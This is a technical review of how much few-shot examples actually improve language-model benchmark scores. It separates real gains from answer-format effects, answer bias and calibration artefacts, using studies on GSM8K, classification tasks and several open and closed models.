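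Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same GSM8K score with eight examples as with none, but many of its mistakes were different. Cheng and colleagues count 91 questions that it got wrong both ways, 92 that it got wrong only without examples and 91 that it got wrong only with them. Adding examples therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 questions, about one in seven of the total, so it is probably too strong to say that the model ignores the examples. Any change to a prompt has some effect of this kind, and testing two rewordings of the zero-shot prompt would show how much.

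Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek R1 or the stronger Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional examples. Six examples from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH, but elsewhere the improvement over zero-shot was small or absent.

### Three models that still gained

The result was different for LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. With the same prompts and corrected scoring, worked examples raised their accuracy substantially.

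Size alone does not explain which models gained from examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, while Qwen-7B, an earlier model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters, did better with them. Size does seem to matter within a generation, since LLaMA3.2-3B did best without examples and LLaMA3.2-1B did not.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that examples give these models intermediate steps that they struggle to produce themselves. Newer models would need this less because their training data contained many worked solutions. This would also explain why earlier studies, which used older models, found that choosing examples well improved reasoning.

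These three few-shot gains are the best candidates in this study for a new capability. The prompt already specified step-by-step reasoning and the answer format, and the corrected scoring should have removed most of the credit for formatting the final answer well. Answer bias is also an unlikely cause because the answer can be any number.

Two less interesting explanations remain. First, a weak model may not box its answer when asked, so a program that reads only the box would miss it. Examples with boxed answers would then raise the score by correcting the format. Cheng and colleagues say they processed the responses to remove such effects, but they do not report how many stayed unreadable. Second, an older model may respond poorly to the instruction to reason step by step. Examples could then lead it to write out working it could already do, which would be closer to task recognition than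 to learning a method.

The scrambling tests could have helped here, but Cheng and colleagues ran them only on the three Qwen2.5 models, which had gained little or nothing from the worked examples. If LLaMA2-7B kept its gain when the words of the solutions were shuffled, the steps could not be the cause. A sharper test would use fluent solutions that apply the wrong method, since these keep the style of the working without showing the model a correct method.

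### The same solutions, read two ways

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, report how many answers were unreadable. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, using randomly chosen examples and averaging over ten runs. They extracted answers in two ways. One was a rule that looks for four hash signs followed by a number, and the other was a further prompt asking the model to return only its final answer as a single number.

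Both methods started from the same solutions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The fourth column follows from the two before it.

| Examples | Correct, by rule | Unreadable, by rule | Correct among those the rule could read | Correct, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 84 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 88 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 87 | 86.4 |
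| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 85 | 84.5 |

Going from one example to sixteen raises the score by 78 points under the rule but lowers it by 2.4 points under the prompt. Among the readable answers, the share that were correct stays between 84% and 88%, so the extra examples taught the model to write hash signs but did not visibly improve its mathematics. An instruction stating the answer format worked almost as well as the extra examples, with a single example scoring 83.3% under the rule.

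One risk of prompt-based extraction is that a model might correct its solution when given the second request. The table suggests that this was rare for Qwen2.5-7B, since the prompt-based scores are never much higher than the share correct among readable answers.

Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with the bare problem but at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. Format cannot explain the drop, because only 0.6% of the answers were unreadable at that 74.2% setting. Pushkin and colleagues attribute it to distraction, since the model has to adapt to an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. Their best evidence is that replacing the human-written solutions with correct ones Mathstral had written itself raised its score to between 81.6% and 83.6%, recovering most of the loss.

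They make a similar argument for Qwen2.5-7B, but the numbers support it less well. They write that the model scored at most 83.4% with dataset examples, against 88.6% without. But their table also includes a score of 87.6% with four examples and prompt-based extraction, which shrinks the gap from 5.2 points to 1, or about 13 questions. The gap is 3.3 points if the zero-shot prompt includes "Let's think step by step", which raised the zero-shot score to 90.9%. The claim that dataset examples significantly hold back models with good reasoning training therefore rests mostly on Mathstral.

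Llama-3.1-8B did benefit from examples, but beginning its response with "Let's think step by step" helped at least as much. It scored 67.3% with the bare problem, 81.4% with the phrase, and at most 80.3% with dataset examples. Someone who compared only 67.3% with 80.3% would see a 13-point few-shot gain and might conclude that the model had learned how to solve the problems.

One of Llama's responses shows how a phrase can have such a large effect. The problem asks how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, and the answer is 15 litres. Llama begins with "16 liters", reaches 15 in its explanation, and then continues until it returns to 16. It had committed to an answer before doing the working. Either a phrase or an example in the prompt can avoid this by putting the working first.

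Llama's own solutions also worked as examples. Four of them raised its score from 67.3% to 77.7%. A model can hardly learn a missing method from solutions it wrote itself, although Pushkin and colleagues added some information by keeping only solutions with correct final answers.

### LLaDA's 48-point gain

In *LogicDiff*, Aman (2026) reports a much larger gain for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them over many steps. The standard method first fills the blanks the model is most confident about. LLaDA scored 22.0% on GSM8K with no examples and 70.0% with eight.

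Besides adding examples, Aman raised the response limit from 256 tokens in the zero-shot test to 512 in the few-shot test. The number of steps stayed at 256, so the few-shot model filled twice as many blanks per step. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the 48 points came from the examples.

Aman argues that filling the easiest blanks first damages the reasoning by delaying words such as "therefore", and that worked examples show the model a better order. To test this, Aman added a small classifier that makes the model fill in premises before conclusions. With no examples and the same 256-token limit, the score rose from 22.0% to 60.7%. So a change of order alone can recover most of the gain, and LLaDA must already have been able to solve many of these problems.

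Other work on the same model suggests that the 22.0% baseline is unusually low:

- *d1* (2025), a study of training methods for diffusion models, measured 76.7% without examples at 256 tokens and 78.2% at 512. It filled the response in blocks from left to right.
- *DyLLM* (2026) used five examples and scored 77.8% with such blocks and 58.1% without them.
- *PIG* (2026) also used five examples. It scored 72% when the prompt had the chat format that LLaDA expects and 31% when it was plain text, with the same flexible extraction.
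- *Streaming-dLLM* (2026) scored 77.5% with five examples at 512 tokens, and longer limits added almost nothing.

At 512 tokens, LLaDA scored 78.2% with no examples in one study and 77.5% with five in another. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it makes a large effect of examples unlikely once the other settings are good. The *d1* results also suggest that the length limit was not the main problem, since doubling it from 256 tokens added only 1.5 points. Length could have mattered more in Aman's set-up, but testing that would require a run with eight examples at 256 tokens or none at 512.

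### Harder problems and reasoning models

All three models in the study by Pushkin and colleagues date from 2024, and GSM8K is easy by current standards. On harder problems, extraction less often explains a low score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that six models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers read examples of the failed responses and concluded that the mathematics was wrong.

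Base models from 2026 can still depend on worked examples. Yandex's open-model technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), compares several such models. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, examples with longer working generally gave higher scores. Yandex gave no examples on AIME and other hard competitions because examples can limit how long a model reasons.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Yandex reports scores with one worked example and with none. These are percentages solved on a single attempt:

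| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | Close to zero |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the example, because the models always chose the most likely token when they had one and sampled at random when they did not. Even so, one example is unlikely to have taught DeepSeek's model to program. Yandex notes that base models often make formatting errors. Without an example, a base model may also fail to start a solution. AliceAI's final training stage included many long reasoning traces, which probably explains why it did better without an example.

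In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to make examples as helpful as possible for reasoning models. They tested Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek R1's output, with up to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions in the style of R1. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 points with three. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 points.

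These models clearly used the examples, since Wang and colleagues found that they often copied steps from a similar problem when those steps did not apply. In one case, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8, but the example was about minimizing the difference between two four-digit numbers and the question was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the example's method of splitting the digits into two groups with nearly equal sums, and so missed what divisibility required.

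Wang and colleagues then had the models write their reasoning with the example in view and removed it before the final answer. This recovered part of the loss, but scores stayed below zero-shot. A longer procedure worked better. The model compares the two problems, notes which strategies carry over, and solves the new problem from those notes alone. This raised the closed model GPT-4.1 from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME. The procedure also gives the model extra computation, but it beat other methods that use more computation on each answer. The solved problems may therefore contain something useful that models do not pick up from an ordinary few-shot prompt.

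## Correcting answer bias without giving examples

A model that classifies film reviews can score lower because it is biased toward the answer "Positive". If examples raise its score by reducing that bias, then correcting the bias directly should also raise the score, with no examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues developed such a correction, contextual calibration, and applied it to GPT-3 with and without examples. Their results let us estimate how much of the few-shot gain is achievable without examples.

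### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues trace GPT-3's answer bias to three tendencies. One of them, majority-label bias, is a preference for answers that are common in the prompt. When the prompt had a single example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time.

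Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. After three favourable reviews followed by an unfavourable one, the same model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority. Recency helps explain why reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the unfavourable review came first and 51.3% when the favourable one did. Both prompts contain the same information about sentiment, so the 37-point difference is hard to attribute to anything the model learned from the examples.

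Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that are common in its training text. With no examples, GPT-3 chose the DBPedia topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset has equal numbers of each. Across the 14 topics, GPT-3 tended to choose labels whose names are more common on the web more often (correlation 0.67).

The first two biases come from the examples themselves. Adding examples can therefore introduce a bias as well as remove one.

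### Contextual calibration, step by step

Contextual calibration measures the bias with an input that has no content:

1. Put "N/A" where the review would go, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and record the probability of each label.
2. For a real review, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for that label.
3. Choose the label with the largest result.

As a formula:

score(label) = p(label | review, examples) ÷ p(label | "N/A", examples)

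"N/A" is neither favourable nor unfavourable, so an unbiased model would give each label 50%. Given "N/A" after the two-shot film prompt ("Subpar acting", then "Beautiful film"), GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". If a lukewarm review then gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the uncorrected answer is "Positive". Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is "Negative".

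With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. A review at 65% still ranks above one at 58%. The correction therefore leaves discrimination unchanged, and any accuracy it adds comes from information already in the probabilities.

The procedure needs no labelled data, and it works the same way when the prompt has no examples. Zhao and colleagues average over three contentless inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. The choice of input affects accuracy somewhat. For film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the contentless input, and 79.4% with "the man."

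### How much of GPT-3's gain the correction reproduces

These are accuracies in percent for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues do not report the shares in the last column, which are calculated from their figures.

| Task | No examples | No examples, corrected | Eight examples | Eight examples, corrected | Part of the eight-example gain that correction reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
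| News topics (AG News) | 43.9 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 30.0 of 35.2 points (85%) |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 22.0 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 37.7 of 60.3 (63%) |
| Entailment, three labels (CB) | 30.4 | 48.2 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 17.8 of 29.2 (61%) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 71.6 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 4.2 of 24.0 (18%) |
| Facts (LAMA) | 23.5 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 6.6 of 40.3 (16%) |
| Entailment, two labels (RTE) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 0 of 8.4 |
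| Question types (TREC) | 47.4 | 57.4 | 45.6 | 66.9 | No gain to reproduce |

(Entailment tasks ask whether one text follows from another.)

On AG News, correcting answer bias without examples achieves most of the accuracy gain that eight examples provide. But the examples do not necessarily work by removing the same bias. Correcting the eight-example prompt adds another 5.2 points, so the examples left some bias in place or introduced some of their own. Correcting both prompts gives a fairer comparison, in which eight examples add 10.4 points on AG News and 27.2 on DBPedia.

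On TREC, eight examples lowered the large model's uncorrected score by 1.8 points but raised its corrected score by 9.5, so answer bias had hidden a gain. The 2.7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on film reviews, where eight examples lowered its uncorrected score from 57.2% to 54.0% but raised its corrected score from 71.4% to 82.0%. Correcting for bias can therefore reveal a benefit from examples as well as remove an apparent one. More examples did not always help, since the large model's best corrected TREC score, 75.7%, came with a single example.

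The few-shot gain that remains after correction may still come from recognising the format or task. On film reviews, one example took the large model from 71.6% to 93.3%, and seven more added only 2.3 points. One labelled review can hardly teach a model to judge sentiment. The film prompts in Zhao and colleagues' appendix have the form "Review: … Answer:", which doesn't indicate what the question is until the first example supplies it.

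LAMA's prompts are unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in", which a model could reasonably complete with a year. An example can show that the answer should be a place, but, as on WebQuestions, the facts must come from the model's memory.

RTE is harder to interpret. GPT-3 began at 57.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and correction did not help. The two corrected scores differ by 7.7 points. These figures do not distinguish recognising the task from learning something about it.

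The shares are rough estimates because each zero-shot score comes from one prompt, and each eight-shot score is an average over five random sets of examples, with a standard deviation that reached 11.3 points on CB. The shares also come from a 2020 base model given sparse prompts. An instruction-tuned model given a list of labels has a different zero-shot baseline.

### When "N/A" is not neutral

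Contextual calibration depends on the contentless input being neutral, and for some tasks it isn't. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested Google's closed PaLM 2 models on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match, and the model leans towards saying the sentence answers the question. The correction then lowers the probability of that answer too much. With one example of each class in the prompt, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smallest version, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

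Their alternative, batch calibration, estimates the bias from real inputs. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of unlabelled test cases and subtracts that average:

score(label) = log p(label | input, examples) − average of log p(label | other inputs, examples)

Batch calibration worked well with about ten unlabelled cases. Over 13 tasks with one example per class, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. For the larger PaLM 2-L, the averages were 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of examples per class from zero to four, the corrected and uncorrected scores drew closer on some tasks with more examples, as one would expect if the examples were already correcting some of the same bias.

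Batch calibration treats any overall preference for one answer as bias, even when that answer is correct more often than the others. In the Ukrainian court decisions that Ovcharov used, 84% of the cases had the outcome "granted", so a batch correction could push a model away from that answer when it was right.

Long labels cause another problem because their extra tokens lower their probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that plain contextual calibration overcorrects for this. It divides each label's probability by that label's probability for contentless inputs, which is tiny for long labels, so the model picks long labels whatever the input. With five examples, the open Llama 3.1 8B averaged a macro-F1 of 54.2 across eight datasets without correction and 15.4 with plain contextual calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and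 von der Wense raised the average to 63.5 by first taking the nth root of an n-token label's probability, which gives an average per token, and then dividing by the same average for contentless inputs.

In one comparison, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored higher with this correction alone (an average of 42.4) than with five examples alone (38.7). But the prompts did not list the allowed labels, and one of the datasets has 77 of them, so five examples could show only a few. On AG News, where five examples can cover all four topics, the correction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the correction made adjustments the model no longer needed.

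### Answer bias in recent open models

Answer bias also appears in models newer than GPT-3. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their correction resembles batch calibration, but it takes its averages from 100 separate questions in which each answer is correct equally often. This prevents a real majority of one answer from being corrected as bias, but it requires some labelled questions.

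For Llama 3.1 8B, with an instruction and two examples in every prompt, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | Version | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no (bAbI) | Base | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Arithmetic, yes or no | Base | 74.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
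| | Instruction-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Social science, four options (MMLU) | Base | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.9 |

On reading comprehension, the instruction-tuned model led the base model by 27.6 points before correction and by 0.8 after RBCorr. On arithmetic, the base model moved ahead after correction. Nearly all of the tuned model's advantage on these two tests therefore came from its weaker bias, but an evaluator who saw only the uncorrected scores would have attributed it to better reading or arithmetic. On the social science questions, there was little bias to remove, and contextual calibration made the base model perform much worse.

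The direction of the bias has changed since GPT-3. In the yes-or-no prompts, the first example's answer was "No" and the second's was "Yes". Recency bias would favour "Yes", but the models leaned towards "No". In the entailment prompts, the examples had the labels 0 and 2, but the models strongly preferred 1, which no example had. Llama 3.1 8B never chose 2, the last label in the prompt.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found a similar departure from the GPT-3 pattern. They tested 20 pairs of label words on five open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. When the last label in an alternating prompt affected the answer, the models became less likely to choose that label. A word's frequency in ordinary text did not predict the bias either. Where one label was at least 2.5 times as common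 as the other, the bias favored the more common one in 7 of 14 cases. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the later bias in 33 of 45 cases.

Some of these biases were extreme. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, all five models answered "circle" to nearly every input, whether the prompt contained four examples or thirty. Examples could also create a bias. The diffusion model iLLaDA slightly favoured "safe" with no examples, but answered "unsafe" to every query when given four or more examples, even though they included both labels.

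Guo and Yuan then used the corrections to test whether these models could still distinguish the inputs. They took 45 combinations of model and label pair in which, with eight examples, the probabilities favoured one label almost regardless of the input. Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance between the labels in 16. Batch calibration did so in all 45, and accuracy also recovered in 36 of them. In those 36, the model had been distinguishing the inputs even though its uncorrected accuracy was close to chance. In the other nine, accuracy did not improve, so batch calibration gave no evidence that the model could distinguish the inputs.

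The same experiment helps explain why contextual calibration fails so often. The bias on an empty input can be much smaller than the bias on real inputs, so subtracting it removes too little. Contextual calibration never worked in the 18 severe cases where the empty input showed less than 55% of the full bias.

These failure rates are probably not typical. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored near chance on ordinary film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", where the original GPT-3 reached 95.6% with eight examples. The prompts had no instruction, only sentences followed by "Answer:" and a label, which may suit a chat model badly. But the diagnostic method does not depend on the rates. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, also uses it, applying both contextual and batch calibration to check whether known answer biases explain its models' lopsided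 predictions.

### Moving the cut-off and re-ranking the cases

When the prompt is fixed, all the corrections so far except the label-length adjustment add a constant to each label's log-probability. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) show in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* that this can only shift the decision threshold. If a two-label model ranks cases in the wrong order, scoring unfavourable reviews higher than favourable ones, a shift can at best roughly match guessing.

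Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, propose a method with a more ambitious aim but the same limit. They noticed that the subject matter of the examples can bias the answers even when the labels are balanced and in the same order. On AG News, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 34% when the examples leaned towards business stories and 25% when they leaned towards world news. To correct this, they hide each example's label in turn, ask the model to classify that example using the others, and average the resulting probabilities, giving half of the weight to versions with the words shuffled. They then divide the probabilities for a new input by this average.

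With eight examples, the correction raised GPT-J's macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 across 27 datasets. When unrelated numbers replaced the labels, so the model had to learn their meaning from the examples, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Jang and colleagues conclude that the method helps models learn new links between inputs and labels. But the method divides by an average that is the same for every new input, so it cannot change how the inputs rank. The model must already have learned the link well enough to produce that gain, and the bias was hiding it.

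The method also needs a separate estimate for every set of examples, which takes a lot of computation when a system picks different examples for each query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) raises the same problem with contextual calibration.

Gundem and colleagues go further by adding a slope. In their supervised calibration, m is the logarithm of one label's probability divided by a reference label's, and the corrected value is

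w × m + b

The methods that only shift the threshold fix w at 1 and choose b. With two labels, any positive w amounts to shifting the threshold. A negative w reverses the order of the cases, so a model that is reliably wrong becomes useful. With more than two labels, using different values of w for different labels can also change which label scores highest in ways that no shift could.

To choose w and b, they put some of the examples in the prompt and used the rest as test questions with known answers. With eight examples, this raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 24% to 44% on SST-5, which grades film reviews on five levels, while the shifting methods reached about 25%. The slope for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19, so a stronger preference for "negative" counted as weak evidence for "very negative". Across nine datasets and three open models (Qwen2-7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B,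 all instruction-tuned), macro-F1 improved by an average of 11.1 points over no correction and 7.1 over batch calibration.

Not all of supervised calibration's gains came from re-ranking. The method also averages predictions over many smaller prompts, and a version with the slope fixed at 1 already beat the older corrections. It is also a small classifier, separate from the language model, that learns from the examples' labels. Its gains show that the language model's probabilities contained usable information that the model itself had not learned to use.

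Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, adjust a model's input instead of its output. A model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method changes the embeddings of the examples but not the text. At each step, it makes several small random changes to the embeddings, measures how much probability the model then gives to the examples' own answers, and moves the embeddings in the direction that raises that probability. The adjusted prompt can affect each new input differently, so this method can change how cases rank against each other.

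They tested it on ICLEval, a benchmark that replaces facts with random strings so that the answers have to come from the prompt. Adding it to ordinary few-shot prompting raised average exact-match accuracy across 12 tasks from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these gains may come from better formatting, since an answer had to match the expected string exactly. Accuracy did not improve on the two tasks that only required copying from the prompt.

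On one task, a true-or-false check for duplicates, the adjustment raised Qwen3-4B's confidence in the examples' answers a lot but raised its accuracy only from 73% to 75%. Saglam and Kalogerias say the model became surer of "True" or "False" without getting better at choosing between them. Contextual calibration did worse on this task, lowering accuracy to 60% for Qwen3-4B and from 69% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B.

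### What closed services prevent

GPT-3 was a closed model, but in 2021 OpenAI's service returned its answer probabilities, which were all Zhao and colleagues needed. Researchers at Google ran the tests on PaLM 2. Outsiders cannot repeat either study on a current closed model that returns only text. They can count how often each label appears, but cannot tell which answers a correction would change.

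Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating a closed model's bias by sampling many answers, but warn that this may be less precise. For example, it takes more than 600 samples of the lukewarm review above to get a margin of error small enough to distinguish its 58% for "Positive" from the 61.8% for "N/A". Another difficulty is that a reasoning model may respond to "N/A" by pointing out that the review is missing.

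An evaluator also cannot reliably reuse a correction from an open model. Bhatt and Ivanova tried reusing corrections between models of the same family, between prompts and between datasets. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets. The supervised method needs answer probabilities too, and adjusting embeddings requires access to the model's input layer, which a text-only service does not provide. For most current closed models, evaluators therefore have only the generated answers as evidence, which they can sort by how the answers change when examples are added.

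## Separating format, label set and discrimination

In 2024, Long and colleagues proposed a way to divide the few-shot gain into parts for label set, format and discrimination. They compare a model's answers to each test item with and without demonstrations. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models.

### Three groups of answers

A program puts each answer into one of three groups:

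- **Outside the label set.** One model classified a story about John Kerry's presidential campaign as "Politics", which is not an AG News category.
- **Unreadable.** The answer is an allowed one, but in wording that the program does not recognise, such as "No Entailment" for "non-entailment".
- **Readable.** The program recognises the answer. Only these answers can score.

With N test items, the three parts of the gain are:

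label set = (right answers that were outside the label set before − right answers that moved outside it) ÷ N

format = (right answers that were unreadable before − right answers that became unreadable) ÷ N

discrimination = (readable answers that went from wrong to right − readable answers that went from right to wrong) ÷ N

Every right answer gained or lost belongs to exactly one of these parts, so they add up to the whole gain. Suppose a model answers 100 items, and all of its answers are readable once the prompt contains demonstrations:

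| Zero-shot answer | Items | Right without demonstrations | Right with demonstrations | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the label set | 20 | 0 | 14 | Label set: +14 |
| Unreadable | 15 | 0 | 11 | Format: +11 |
| Readable | 65 | 50 | 49 (six became right, seven became wrong) | Discrimination: −1 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 74 | +24 |

The score rises by 24 points even though the model does slightly worse on the items it had already answered readably.

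The line between the first two groups is not sharp. When asked whether two sentences were equivalent, one model replied that they described similar events but were "not exactly the same". Long and colleagues classed this answer as outside the label set, but a person might well read it as "non-equivalent".

### Results for four models

Long and colleagues tested two closed OpenAI models, a June 2023 version of ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and two open ones, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Their nine datasets cover film reviews, entailment, paraphrase, hate speech, news topics and question types. Each few-shot prompt had five randomly chosen demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five such draws.

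The zero-shot prompts named the task but did not list the labels. For film reviews, the whole instruction was "Please perform Sentiment Classification task." A model had to guess the label set, which left a lot for demonstrations to fix.

These are the average results in percentage points. Llama 2's averages leave out the two hate-speech datasets, where its safety training prevented meaningful answers.

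| Model | Label set | Format | Discrimination | Whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 |

The label-set part of the gain was largest on TREC, between 20 and 57 points. TREC's six question types include "description and abstract concept", a name no model is likely to guess. Only 9% of Mistral's zero-shot answers on TREC were readable, and demonstrations raised its score from 6% to 65%.

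Discrimination improved on some tasks and got worse on others. ChatGPT improved on all four sentence-pair datasets, by 4.8 and 6.9 points on the two entailment datasets and by 9.5 points on each of the two paraphrase datasets. It lost 16.6 points on one of the hate-speech datasets. All four models lost 2 or 3 points on AG News.

Among ChatGPT's readable answers, 13.1% went from wrong to right and 10.4% went from right to wrong, so the small average change hides many changes in individual answers. Some of these are probably due to chance, because Long and colleagues generated answers by random sampling, and a second run of the same prompt would also have changed some of them. Running the zero-shot prompt twice would show how many answers change by chance.

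Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 32 labelled film reviews to Llama 3.1 8B, each with the instruction to output only "positive" or "negative". The model scored 98.2%. They then edited the reviews to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Every example was still correct, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

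Format also affects scores on tasks with no fixed labels. Long and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct summarise dialogues and scored the summaries by their word overlap with human ones. Five examples raised the score from 26.4 to 32.3. When they rewrote the example summaries in a formal style, the score rose only to 27.6, so most of the gain came from copying the human writers' style.

### Where the parts do not add up

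The three parts should add up to the whole gain, but in the published results their sum is sometimes much smaller. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, ChatGPT gained 36.3 points and the parts add up to 18.6. Only 11.8% of its zero-shot answers were invalid, meaning unreadable or outside the label set, so fixing all of them could have added at most 11.8 points. Unless the accuracy figures are wrong, at least 24.5 points must have come from answers that were valid in both the zero-shot and few-shot runs, far more than the 9.5 points reported for discrimination. The same calculation gives at least 17 points on the medical paraphrase dataset, where the reported discrimination gain is also 9.5. Llama 2's results have the same problem on both datasets.

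If discrimination is instead defined as the gain left after subtracting the label-set and format parts, it averages 5.2 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 3.4 for Llama 2 and −1.4 for Mistral. Label set and format still account for most of the gain in every model, but discrimination now contributes about as much as format for ChatGPT.

Some of this larger figure may be bias correction, because the formulas count any gain from reducing a bias towards one label as discrimination. Only about 40% of ChatGPT's readable zero-shot answers on MRPC were right, which is worse than guessing between two labels and suggests that it strongly favoured one. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) reports a clear case of such bias, in which models without demonstrations tended to give the negative label every time. A few-shot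 prompt largely ended this, and two of the three models reached 84% to 86% accuracy.

### Listing the labels instead

If demonstrations mainly supply the label set and the format, a sentence listing the allowed labels should raise accuracy about as much. In three of Long and colleagues' four models it did. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Task name only | Labels listed | Five demonstrations | Labels and demonstrations |
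|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

(The gains implied here differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the published figures disagree on a few datasets.)

Listing the labels raised the readable share of answers from 79% to 99% for ChatGPT and from 81% to 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

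Llama 2 was the exception. It often did not follow the list, and 13% of its answers were still unreadable or outside the label set. But these unusable answers do not explain the whole gain from demonstrations. On the medical paraphrase dataset, Llama 2 scored 60.2% with the labels listed and 78.2% with demonstrations, although only 7.4% of its answers to the first prompt were unusable. More than 10 of the 18 points must therefore have come from answers that were already usable, through better discrimination, a weaker bias or both.

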